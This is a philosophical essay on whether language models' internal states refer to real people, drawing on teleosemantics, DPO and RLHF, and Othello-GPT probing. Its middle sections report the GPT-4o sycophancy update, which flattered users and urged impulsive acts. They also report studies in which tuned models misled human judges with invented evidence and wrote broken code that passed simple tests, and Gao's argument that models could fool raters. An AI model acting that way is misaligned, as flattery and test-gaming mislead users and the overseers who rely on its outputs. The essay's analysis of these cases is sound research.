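Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Every effect carries some information about its cause, so the theories usually add that the system must use the information. A text-only model has no direct contact with fires or nurses, but the people who wrote its training text have had it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the world leaves an "imprint" on language through these writers. Even word order carries some of this information, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", which lists events in the order they happened.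 Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have told them, but their thoughts are still about uranium. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that such a model, unlike a person, depends on others for everything, and they call this a substantial difference.

The selection requirement comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its function. Similarly, some cells in the visual part of the brain have the function of detecting edges. They sometimes fire in response to a drawing that suggests a triangle but has no edge there. The cells then misrepresent the drawing, because evolution kept them for detecting edges. The same reasoning applies to the frog whose brain state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If frogs still have that state because it helps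 them catch flies, then it is about flies, and it misrepresents a bee as a fly when a bee triggers it.

Learning can also select states within a single lifetime. A state can be wrong much of the time and still keep its function. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass is usually running from nothing, but the state that makes it run may still be about predators, because missing one could be fatal.

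### What next-token prediction is for

It's easy to show that a model's states carry information about people, but harder to show that training selected those states because they carry it. In pre-training, the right answer is whatever token comes next in the text. If a web page claims that nurses get used to night shifts within two days, pre-training on that page makes the model more likely to produce the claim, whether or not it is true.

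Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's proximate function. They distinguish it from the model's ultimate functions, the broader goals it serves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. An ultimate function is world-involving if success depends on how things are outside the text. They argue mainly that preference tuning can give models such functions, because people judge the models' answers by standards such as accuracy. They suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can do so in limited domains such as board games.

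### A preference pair about a nurse

In the best-known form of preference tuning, judges compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict the judges' choices. The chatbot learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the second model and trains the chatbot directly on the judged pairs. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a toy example in which the judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain.

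Suppose a user asks whether a nurse who works permanent nights will eventually stop having trouble with her sleep. One answer is that she may not, because most people's body clocks never fully adjust to night work. The other is that everybody adjusts within two days. A well-informed judge prefers the accurate answer. DPO then calculates a loss for the pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

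An answer's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before the tuning. It is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive if it has gone up. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The developers choose β, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

Before the first update, both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Each update adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. Suppose after several updates the accurate answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the false one has a log-ratio of −1. The accurate answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the false one about 0.37 times. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss has fallen to about 0.554. Updates on this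 pair get slightly weaker as the difference grows.

Nothing in the formula mentions nurses or truth. If somebody swapped the labels on the two answers, the same arithmetic would make the false one more probable. The connection to the world comes from the judge's reason for choosing. If people really did adjust to night work in two days, a well-informed judge would have preferred the other answer, and the updates would have strengthened different internal states. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière call the standard world-involving. States that help the model produce accurate answers survive the tuning because they carry information about the facts, and carrying it becomes their function. (Whether training selects for the facts or only for the judge's approval is a further question.)

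A single pair of answers couldn't establish that tuning selected states for tracking the facts. The accurate answer about the nurse is also the more cautious one, so a state that favoured words like "may" and "most" would have helped just as much. Other pairs would have to include blunt true answers and cautious false ones. The more the pairs vary in everything except which answer is true, the stronger the case becomes.

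### From facts about sleep to people

The toy example is about sleep, so it already involves facts about people's bodies. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the other usual aims of preference tuning, helpfulness and harmlessness, are arguably world-involving too. To be harmless, a model has to avoid outputs that could have bad consequences in the real world, so it must be sensitive to what its outputs might cause.

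A parent might ask a chatbot whether to dip a newborn's dummy in honey. Judges prefer the answer that warns against it, because honey can contain spores that cause botulism in babies under a year old. The baby has never written anything, and perhaps nobody has written about her. The honey's effect on her depends on her gut, not on any text. On this account, if tuning keeps a state because it carries information about what harms babies, the state is about babies like her.

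Examples like this favour the view that the model's concept "human" refers to embodied people, rather than to writers, characters or patterns of word use. A concept of writers would leave out the baby, because babies don't write. A concept of characters would include babies in fairy tales, but judges wouldn't object to a fairy tale in which a baby lives on honey, so tuning pushes the model to treat real and fictional babies differently. And if the model's state concerned only patterns of word use, harm to an actual baby wouldn't affect whether that state was correct.

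However, no baby eats honey during preference tuning. A frog with a bad fly detector goes hungry, whereas in tuning a judge only reads two answers and picks one. So the state can't have survived because it kept babies safe. At most, it survived because it carried information about what would hurt them. That is enough for Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim, which is about what the state represents. But it means the state's function is to inform answers about harm, not to prevent harm. A model could therefore represent babies accurately without being disposed to protect them in situations unlike those it was tuned on.

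A harder problem is that medical advice about babies usually agrees with the facts about babies, and judges who check an answer will probably rely on the advice. A state that tracked the advice would therefore have helped about as often as a state that tracked what harms babies. Coelho Mollo and Millière think traditional philosophical worries about whether a state has one determinate content are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific theories, meant to explain how a system behaves.

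That may be fair for a frog, but for a chatbot the choice between the two contents could matter in practice. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and it became widely accepted only around 1990 that this increases the risk of cot death. A state that led a model to repeat the advice would have been working properly if it tracked the advice, but terribly wrong if it tracked what harms babies. Selection can give a model a state that tracks what harms babies only if the facts, and not just the advice, affected which answers were selected.

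Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit their claim to the domains in which the tuning emphasized accuracy. A developer might collect thousands of comparisons about medicine and none about the daily lives of shepherds. The word "human" raises a harder problem because it appears both in health leaflets, where judges want accuracy, and in short stories, where they want invention. If the same internal state helps produce both, only its role in producing the leaflet gives it a function that involves real people. It's unclear whether that function would also make the state about real people when it contributes to the story, or whether the state would need to be about them there.

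Within those domains, a model can get people wrong and still represent them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model "prone to occasional hallucinations" can have grounded states, because grounding depends on what training selected those states to do. On this view, the model that gave the false reply about Arve Hjalmar Holmen might have misrepresented him internally as well as in words. But this could be so only if tuning for accuracy had covered questions about private individuals, and developers can hardly have checked answers about many of them.

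### Two models with the same weights

If history gives a state its function, two models can be identical and still differ in what their states are about. Philosophers have argued over a similar case since Donald Davidson imagined a lightning strike in a swamp that happened to produce an exact copy of him. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, Swamp LLM, developers pre-train and tune one model. They also set a second model's weights at random, and by coincidence these exactly match the first model's trained weights.

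The two models would give the same answers to every question about nurses or honey. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states aren't about anything, because people and nurses had no influence on its weights and no training selected those weights for anything. Some of its answers might look right to a reader, but nothing about the model would make those answers successes and others failures.

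They add that fine-tuning could ground the second model fairly quickly. DPO shows how this might happen. Its log-ratios compare the model with an earlier copy of itself, so the loss starts at 0.693 even if the model already gives the accurate answer far more often than the false one, and the first update strengthens whatever helped produce the accurate answer. Presumably this would ground only the states involved. After a day of tuning on health questions, the model's concept of a nurse might refer to real nurses, even if its concept of a lighthouse still didn't refer to real lighthouses. The same could happen to the model from the previous section that learned from text exchanged by machines on a planet without people, if judges on Earth tuned it.

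In a second case, Lucky Pre-Training, one model goes through pre-training and preference tuning, while another goes through only pre-training and by luck ends up with the same weights. The second model does have a history, so its states have whatever functions pre-training can provide. But any state grounded by preference tuning in the first model lacks that grounding in the second. So if harmlessness training is what makes a state about embodied people, the weights alone are not enough to determine whether it is about them, just as they weren't for the models from the two planets.

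Many people find this hard to accept, because it means the difference doesn't affect anyone who uses the two models. A defender can reply that the ordinary model's history explains why it reliably gives good answers, whereas the swamp model gives them only by coincidence. That seems right, though it makes grounding a fact about where the model's reliability came from.

### Whether a small adjustment could matter so much

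Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a "relatively marginal procedure" and isn't why today's models are so impressive. A pre-trained model can already write fluently about nurses. He thinks it would be odd if a little extra training at the end gave a model its first states that are about something.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are grounded has nothing to do with how impressive its outputs are. Many simple animals have grounded states, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs without any. So tuning could introduce a standard of success that depends on the world even if it adds little to what a model can do.

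The reply answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but leaves open whether tuning can give an existing state a new function. DPO keeps a model close to its original behaviour, so most of the states that affect its answers after tuning were there before, and tuning only strengthened or weakened them. Examples from biology suggest that a state can still gain a new function this way. Feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, but flight helps explain why birds still have them, so flight is now one of their functions. Similarly, a state that arose because it helped predict the text of medical websites could have persisted through tuning because it helped the model answer accurately. The argument only applies to the state for "human" if this happened to that particular state, and it wouldn't apply if tuning left that state alone and mostly changed the tone of the answers.

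A reader's comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raises the opposite worry, that their account makes content too easy to have. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as the device that keeps an incubator at a steady temperature, until they behave successfully. By the same reasoning, something inside the controller would seem to be about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this, because they don't think having content requires understanding or a mind, but it shows how modest their conclusion is. If a model's state is about babies only in the way that the controller's state is about temperature, the model can be wrong about babies, but this is far from enough for it to care about them.

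### Grounding borrowed from the judges

Preference tuning relies on people who know what night work or honey does to a body. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, argues that the connection to the world stays with those people and writes that "the grounding lives in the rater." Cojocariu accepts that training is a real form of selection but argues that it selects for acceptable text. The world itself selects frogs, by contrast, because a frog whose detector responds to shadows doesn't eat. Raters do apply standards such as accuracy to a chatbot's writing, but the model receives only their verdict on it.

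It doesn't seem to matter that the standard comes from someone else. A handler who trains a dog to find explosives rewards it for sitting down next to the suitcase that contains them. The dog has no interest in explosives, and the handler has to know where they are, but it is still natural to say that the dog's response has the function of indicating explosives. It also doesn't matter that a verdict contains so little information, since the only feedback a frog gets from its environment is whether it is fed.

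But the dog can smell the explosives, and Cojocariu's other main objection concerns this kind of contact. A frog's fly detector stops responding when the fly is removed. Fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, but no fire was present when the model learned about fire. Cojocariu calls the model's relation to fire causal ancestry and the frog's relation to the fly causal coupling, and argues that teleosemantics owes its plausibility to cases of coupling. Frogs and bees need no language, and the theory explained how their states could have content without assuming that anything already had content.

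Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon stop associating the word "outside" with fresh air, because outside is a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside as a way to relax until somebody trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars" and concludes that its states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

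But a map of Earth is still a map of Earth when somebody takes it to Mars, and it's useless there because it is about somewhere else. If the model's states were about text alone, telling a settler to "Go outside for some fresh air" wouldn't be a mistake, because the sentence is typical of the text. The example also leaves out that users can tell a chatbot about their situation. A settler can describe the vacuum in a message, just as a nurse can write that she has been awake for twenty hours. The nurse's tiredness then causes her message, which changes the model's states. This connection is indirect, and she could be lying, but it shows that the model's connection to people doesn't come only from its training text.

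Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that most people's thoughts about uranium have ancestry and no coupling. Cojocariu can answer that those people had plenty of contact with other things first. A child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and Cojocariu thinks that grounding consists in these encounters, which matter to the child and build up one after another. The word comes later and connects to a grasp of cats that the child already has. On this view, a model starts with words and can't work back from them to such a grasp, and training it on images wouldn't help. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images wouldn't be enough, since they hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

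The disagreement is therefore about whether a system must encounter some things directly before any of its states can be about anything. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who grows up with a screen as his only contact with the outside world. His case is a problem for the view that direct encounters are necessary. Cojocariu could reply that even Izzy has a body and experiences of his own, which the words on the screen could connect to. But it isn't obvious why those experiences would help him think about Peano or about nurses, since he has never encountered either.

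Cojocariu also reports that models' vectors for an ordinary word like "dog" are closer together in sentences about a dog that someone is actually dealing with, such as one that jumped onto the couch, than in general statements about dogs. Cojocariu takes this as a trace left by writers who had met dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because their account starts from such traces, so the finding doesn't favour either side.

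Cojocariu also concludes that no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that has only mastered language. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to agree that testing outputs can't settle this, since Swamp LLM would pass any test that an ordinary model would. They would also look at the system's training history, while Cojocariu would look at whether it has ever encountered anything.

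### Contents that don't match the word "human"

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that tuned models have states about the world, it doesn't follow that any of those states is about humans. They suggest that the contents of these states might be "alien" to human concepts, since a model may track whatever features matter for prediction or reward.

Harmlessness training could easily have this result. Judges mark down answers that would poison a baby, but also answers that libel a company or help someone break into a bank's computers. The state that best explains the model's caution might therefore be about anything an output could damage. Its content would be world-involving, but it would cover banks as well as babies. For most requests, such a state would lead to the same answers as a concern with humans. The answers would differ when a model had to weigh harm to a person against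 harm to a company, and the training pairs may have contained few such cases.

Rhee would also question whether there must be one state for "human". He thinks it misleading to picture reference as a hook between a single word and a single thing. People judge whether someone is talking about Paris by whether the speaker can tell the French city from the one in Texas, accept corrections and carry on a conversation about it. Whatever corresponds to these abilities in a model would be spread over many vectors and overlap with other concepts. Tuning might then have selected some parts of it for accuracy about bodies and left other parts as pre-training made them.

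Many current systems add other parts to the language model, such as web search and a memory of earlier conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content, and they suggest that different parts might get their contents from different histories. In a hospital assistant, for example, a stored note that a patient is allergic to penicillin might be about her because a nurse typed it, while the model that reads the note has only an internal state for patients in general.

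They also expect a good theory of content for neural networks to help predict what will happen when researchers intervene on a state. Researchers could therefore look for alien contents by strengthening a state that seems to be about harm to humans and checking whether the model also becomes more protective of banks. If it did, "human" would be the wrong label for the state, even if there were good reason to think the state was about the world.

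## A chatbot tuned on approval

In real preference tuning, raters pick answers they like, sometimes because an answer is long or sounds confident, whereas the judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's toy example care only about truth. Companies also collect reactions from users during conversations. If tuning keeps whatever wins approval, it may have selected a model's states for tracking approval, and facts about people would have mattered only when they affected approval.

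### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains such updates with several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them.

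This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measured.

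The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For example, if a nurse came home from a terrible night shift and wrote that she was going to resign by email before bed, a model like this might tell her she was being brave and offer to draft the email. She might well press thumbs-up, then regret sending the email by the afternoon.

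OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal that signal's flaws.

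The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

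### Reactions and welfare

A model tuned on approval has had contact with more than text, contrary to what sceptics often say about language models. Living people read its answers and pressed a button, and the model would have turned out differently if they had reacted differently. This is closer than training on old web pages to the contact Cojocariu wanted, which was more like a frog's contact with a fly.

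But the buttons recorded people's reactions, and the nurse's reaction at eight in the morning is poor evidence of whether resigning was good for her. They also recorded nothing about people who weren't using ChatGPT. OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 500 million, but that excludes newborn babies and may exclude the nurse's patients. A concept of humans that depended only on this signal might cover only the people who press the buttons, much as a concept learned from text might cover only writers.

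OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That measure would probably reflect the nurse's regret, but not any harm she never noticed or never attributed to the chatbot.

None of this shows that GPT-4o's internal states were about approval, because OpenAI describes only the model's behaviour, and the other reward signals were still in use. A doctor who flatters his patients may know exactly how ill they are. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, we would need to know why training kept a state to say what it is about.

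### Convincing people of wrong answers

In the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to separate approval from accuracy by using tasks with known right answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the form of preference tuning that trains a second model to predict human judgements. In one task, a small version of Llama-2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs.

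The researchers then asked people to judge answers from before and after the tuning, without telling them which was which. For the passages, 35 people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more when they were right.

| Reward used in the tuning | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | Wrong answers accepted after tuning |
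|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences from a site where users compare chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Human judgements of arguments about passages | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The tuned model that answered questions supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The tuned coding model wrote broken programs that were harder to read but often passed every test a judge thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

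Taken at face value, this suggests that the tuning favoured states that carry information about what a hurried reader will accept. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the experiments, which they say made the tuning unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence is only partial, though they think the bugs are enough to threaten the conclusions. The original numbers are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary tuning does. (They also warn that feedback from annotators is importantly different from feedback from users, and the buttons in ChatGPT collected the second kind.)

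### When agreeing scores higher than correcting

A newer result doesn't depend on those experiments. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) looked at prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

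They also worked out what tuning does with such a reward in an idealized case:

new probability = old probability × e^(k × reward) ÷ Z

Here *k* is how strongly the tuning favours high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that agreeing always earns a reward of 1 and correcting always earns 0.5. With *k* = 1, agreeing gets a weight of 0.2 × e, about 0.54, and correcting gets 0.8 × e^0.5, about 1.32, so the tuned model agrees about 29% of the time. With *k* = 4, it agrees about 65% of the time. If the model had never agreed with the belief before tuning, it would still never agree, whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the original probability, which is zero.

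Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Taking more samples led to more agreement on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and to more correction on prompts where it favoured correction. The second group of prompts was larger, so rewards learned from people seem to select for facts on most questions and for agreement on a large minority. The same internal states may be involved in both.

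They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this, but it applies directly to GPT-4o, since ChatGPT's thumbs-up button lets users rate responses to their own prompts.

### Near causes and far causes

A person's welfare affects a model's weights through approval, and philosophers have long argued about similar intermediaries in perception. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates this "distality problem" with a toad. Certain cells in the toad's midbrain respond to worms, but a worm affects them only by casting a worm-shaped image on the retina. We want to say that the cells are about the worm (the distal cause) rather than the image (the proximal cause). Natural selection doesn't obviously justify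 this, because the mechanism helped toads survive partly by responding to worm-shaped images.

An appeal to information doesn't settle it either. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories relying on information alone place a representation's content at the wrong point in the causal chain. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents outside objects and not light waves or retinal images, and holds that a theory of content has to accommodate this.

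When a chatbot reads the nurse's message, the message is the near cause of its internal state. During training, the nurse reacts with a click, OpenAI turns the click into a score, and the score is the near cause of the change in the chatbot's weights. The internal state could be about the nurse, the text of her message or the score.

Garson distinguishes the problem of which thing a state is about from the problem of which properties it represents that thing as having. Even if the toad's cells are about the worm, they might represent it as food or just as something small, long and moving. Likewise, a model's state could be about the nurse herself and still represent her as pleased rather than as better off. The GPT-4o update mainly raises the problem about properties. Approval is a fact about a living person, so training on it could connect a state to living people without making the state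 represent what matters for protecting them.

Garson defends an answer to the distality problem from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and might later learn its smell. Its internal state can't be about any one of these cues, since the others produce it too. Nor can it be about a fixed list of cues, since the rat can always learn another. What they have in common is the snake. (Schulte appeals instead to constancy mechanisms, such as the one that keeps a tennis ball looking the same size as it approaches. Balthazar objects that this fails for colour.)

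This answer works fairly well for what a chatbot reads. Suppose the same state responds when a user writes that she can't stop crying, when she sends a run of short messages at four in the morning, and when she says something similar in Norwegian. If she explains that she makes jokes when she is frightened, the model might also treat her next joke as a sign of distress. Her distress would then be a better candidate for what the state is about than any string of words. Researchers would have to check that a single state responds in all these cases. They would also have to account for novels, in which invented people show the same signs.

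It works less well for the reward. If thumbs-up is the only signal, the nurse's welfare can affect the model's weights only through her approval. Dretske concedes that there is no principled answer for a creature with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with a tiny magnet. If tuning also rewarded answers that doctors considered safe, and answers that had done no harm according to follow-up records, patients' welfare would explain the rewards better than anyone's approval would. OpenAI does use a mixture of signals, so changing how much each one counts could in principle change what the model's states are about.

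The model's state doesn't have to be about the score, even though all the signals end up as one. Toads' cells persisted because toads that had them left more offspring, but nobody thinks the cells are about offspring. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also applies teleosemantics to language models, by treating training as a process that sets a goal. The score measures success at that goal.

Another teleosemantic approach explains a signal's meaning by what a system does with it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means that there is a leopard, because running up a tree helps a monkey survive when there is a leopard.

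Suppose a state leads a chatbot to praise the nurse's decision to resign. If training rewarded only thumbs-ups, praise was rewarded whenever the user wanted it, whether or not the decision was sensible. So the state means something like "this person wants me to agree". That is a claim about a real person, and it would be false if the nurse was hoping that someone would talk her out of resigning. If she did want praise, the state was correct even if resigning was a disaster for her.

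### What people count as human

More honest raters would help with flattery, but the AI safety researcher Leo Gao raises a problem that honesty doesn't solve. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, he considers a system trained to predict what people will do. A good enough fake can fool people into calling it a tree, so the system predicts best if it learns how people decide what is a tree, including their mistakes. It has much less use for a concept of what is actually a tree, which Gao describes as the concept people might reach after studying enough biology. He isn't sure that this concept is well defined.

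A commenter objected that a model rewarded by a live person for cutting down trees would have to learn which things in the world are trees. Gao replied that the model could fool this person too, for instance by cutting down a tree and putting a papier-mâché one in its place. His argument isn't specific to text, so it also applies to models trained on video.

The same reasoning applies to "human". People online regularly mistake chatbots for humans and sometimes make the opposite mistake. A predictor that learned to copy their judgments would count a friendly chatbot as human and might exclude a nurse who writes stiffly. Raters reward what they think is good for a person, so the predictor could also learn that instead of what is actually good for a person.

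Gao's argument can't be that a foolable concept isn't about trees, because people's own concept is foolable and is about trees anyway. The important difference is in what counts as a mistake. A walker who takes a plastic tree for a real one is wrong. A predictor that expected the walker to call it a tree was right. So the two could use exactly the same procedure, and it would be about trees in the walker but about people's judgements in the predictor. (The printed word "tree" is a separate matter, since on the causal view it could keep its ordinary reference in the predictor's output.)

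I think Gao underestimates how much text there is about people finding out they were wrong. A walker touches a tree, discovers that the bark is plastic, and writes about it, or people on a forum discover that one of its most popular members was a chatbot. Separating what a thing is from what people first took it to be helps predict what comes next in such stories. Gao allows that a concept of actual trees might be useful for the system's own best guess about the world, or easy to derive from that guess, and much of his remaining optimism depends on this. But he expects a system's concepts to move further from ours as it becomes more capable. And if nobody discovers a mistake, neither the text nor the ratings will contain any sign of it.

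### Rewards from programs and from other models

Developers can also train models without asking anyone whether they like the answers. A program can run a model's code against tests, or check each step of a proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours wrong answers, the fault lies in how someone specified it. In Wen and colleagues' coding task, for example, the reward came from a program that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose those tests because their judges checked code in much the same way. If their result holds up, the model learned to pass those tests without learning to write working code.

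A good test suite ties a model's states to whether code works, regardless of anyone's opinion. Very little about people can be checked this way. A program can compare a calculated dose with a formula, but it can't tell whether the patient recovered unless somebody examines her and records the result. Training on those records would be the closest thing to a frog going hungry when it misses a fly. But the distality problem would return, with the record as the near cause and the patient as the far one.

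Developers can also have another model judge the chatbot's answers, often against written rules. Shapira and colleagues take their findings as support for this approach, since it may avoid the annotators' preference for agreement. But the judging model learned about people from text and perhaps from ratings, so if Gao is right, it may have learned only how people judge. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that facts about people can still reach the chatbot through the judging model, just as most of us learn facts about uranium from other people. The chatbot would no longer learn directly from its users' reactions, but that may be no great loss to the nurse. A rule against encouraging rash decisions could have served her better than her own thumbs-up did, even though the person who wrote it didn't know of her.

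## From Othello boards to people: whether matching structure is enough

In preference tuning, facts about people affect a model only through raters' judgments of its answers, and raters may reward flattery. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can give a model internal states that are about the world before anyone has rated its answers. If so, a model might have a concept of people that doesn't depend on what raters like.

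### Why tracking the world can be cheaper

The argument starts from the fact that writers can describe the same situation in many ways. Suppose a hospital has 50 nurses, each of whom always works one of three shifts. Writers have 200 phrases that indicate each shift, such as "slept until three in the afternoon" for nights. A model that memorized every true pairing of a nurse with a phrase would have to store 50 × 200 = 10,000 items. A model that stored each nurse's shift and the phrases for each shift would need only 50 + 3 × 200 = 650. It could also predict pairings that had never appeared in its training text.

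A model has a limited number of weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect training to favour states that track the hidden causes of the text. The more ways there are to express each fact, the more capacity this saves. They add that getting better at next-token prediction is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text more efficiently. If training keeps a state because it carries information about, for example, nurses' shifts, then carrying that information becomes the state's selected function.

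This is a good reason to expect compact states, but it doesn't show what those states refer to. The hospital also has a rota, which the writers may have consulted, and a state that tracked the rota would save just as much space as one that tracked the nurses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a pre-trained model can also pick up a task from examples in a prompt. In one experiment they cite, the prompt paired colour words with numerical colour coordinates, and the model had to continue the mapping. Success depended on the colours themselves. But the model's weights didn't change, so it's less clear that anything was selected as training selects a state. Their main example is a board game.

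### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out each disc's current colour takes some calculation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. One version learned from most of a collection of about 140,500 championship games, and another from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. In new games, the untrained model's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time. Training on championship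 games reduced this to 5.17%, and training on random games reduced it to 0.01%.

Memorization doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a feature from a network's internal activity. Their best nonlinear probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, while simpler linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. But a nonlinear probe can do some calculation of its own, so *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that the probe might have computed the board instead of finding it in the model.

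To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that square changed. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

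Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler pattern, in which the model represented discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, rather than as black or white. A linear probe using these categories was right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding a vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the model's representation, with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 without the change. Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a model uses the categories people find natural. Researchers who look for a state that separates humans from everything else could make the same mistake.

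Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes' accuracy with a baseline that assumes discs never change colour. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this baseline, so the placement of discs explains its accuracy. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe was about 99% accurate and achieved 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear representations of the board state even in one-layer models.

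However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves before it had computed the whole board, perhaps by using shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) took Othello models that made legal moves nearly 100% of the time, trained them further on small, new tasks, and found that they didn't use the board to generalize. A representation of the board can therefore be very useful for predicting moves without serving as general knowledge of the game.

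### A board without a physical board

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to hearing something call out legal moves during your game, then discovering seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. If a player secretly turns over a disc, the seeds no longer match the physical board, but they still match the position that follows from the announced moves. Whether the seeds are then accurate depends on which of the two they are about.

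The 20 million computer-generated games had no physical board, so the internal state is most plausibly about the position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the moves and the rules together determine a unique position at every step.

Othello-GPT shows that a model can develop an internal state for something its training sequences never mention, such as the colour of a disc. This is strong evidence against the idea that such a model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. But a complete and correct list of Othello moves determines the position, whereas real people can differ from what anyone has written about them. A nurse's messages don't determine whether she is tired, and a hospital's reports may omit her or get her wrong.

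### When people died, and what words feel like

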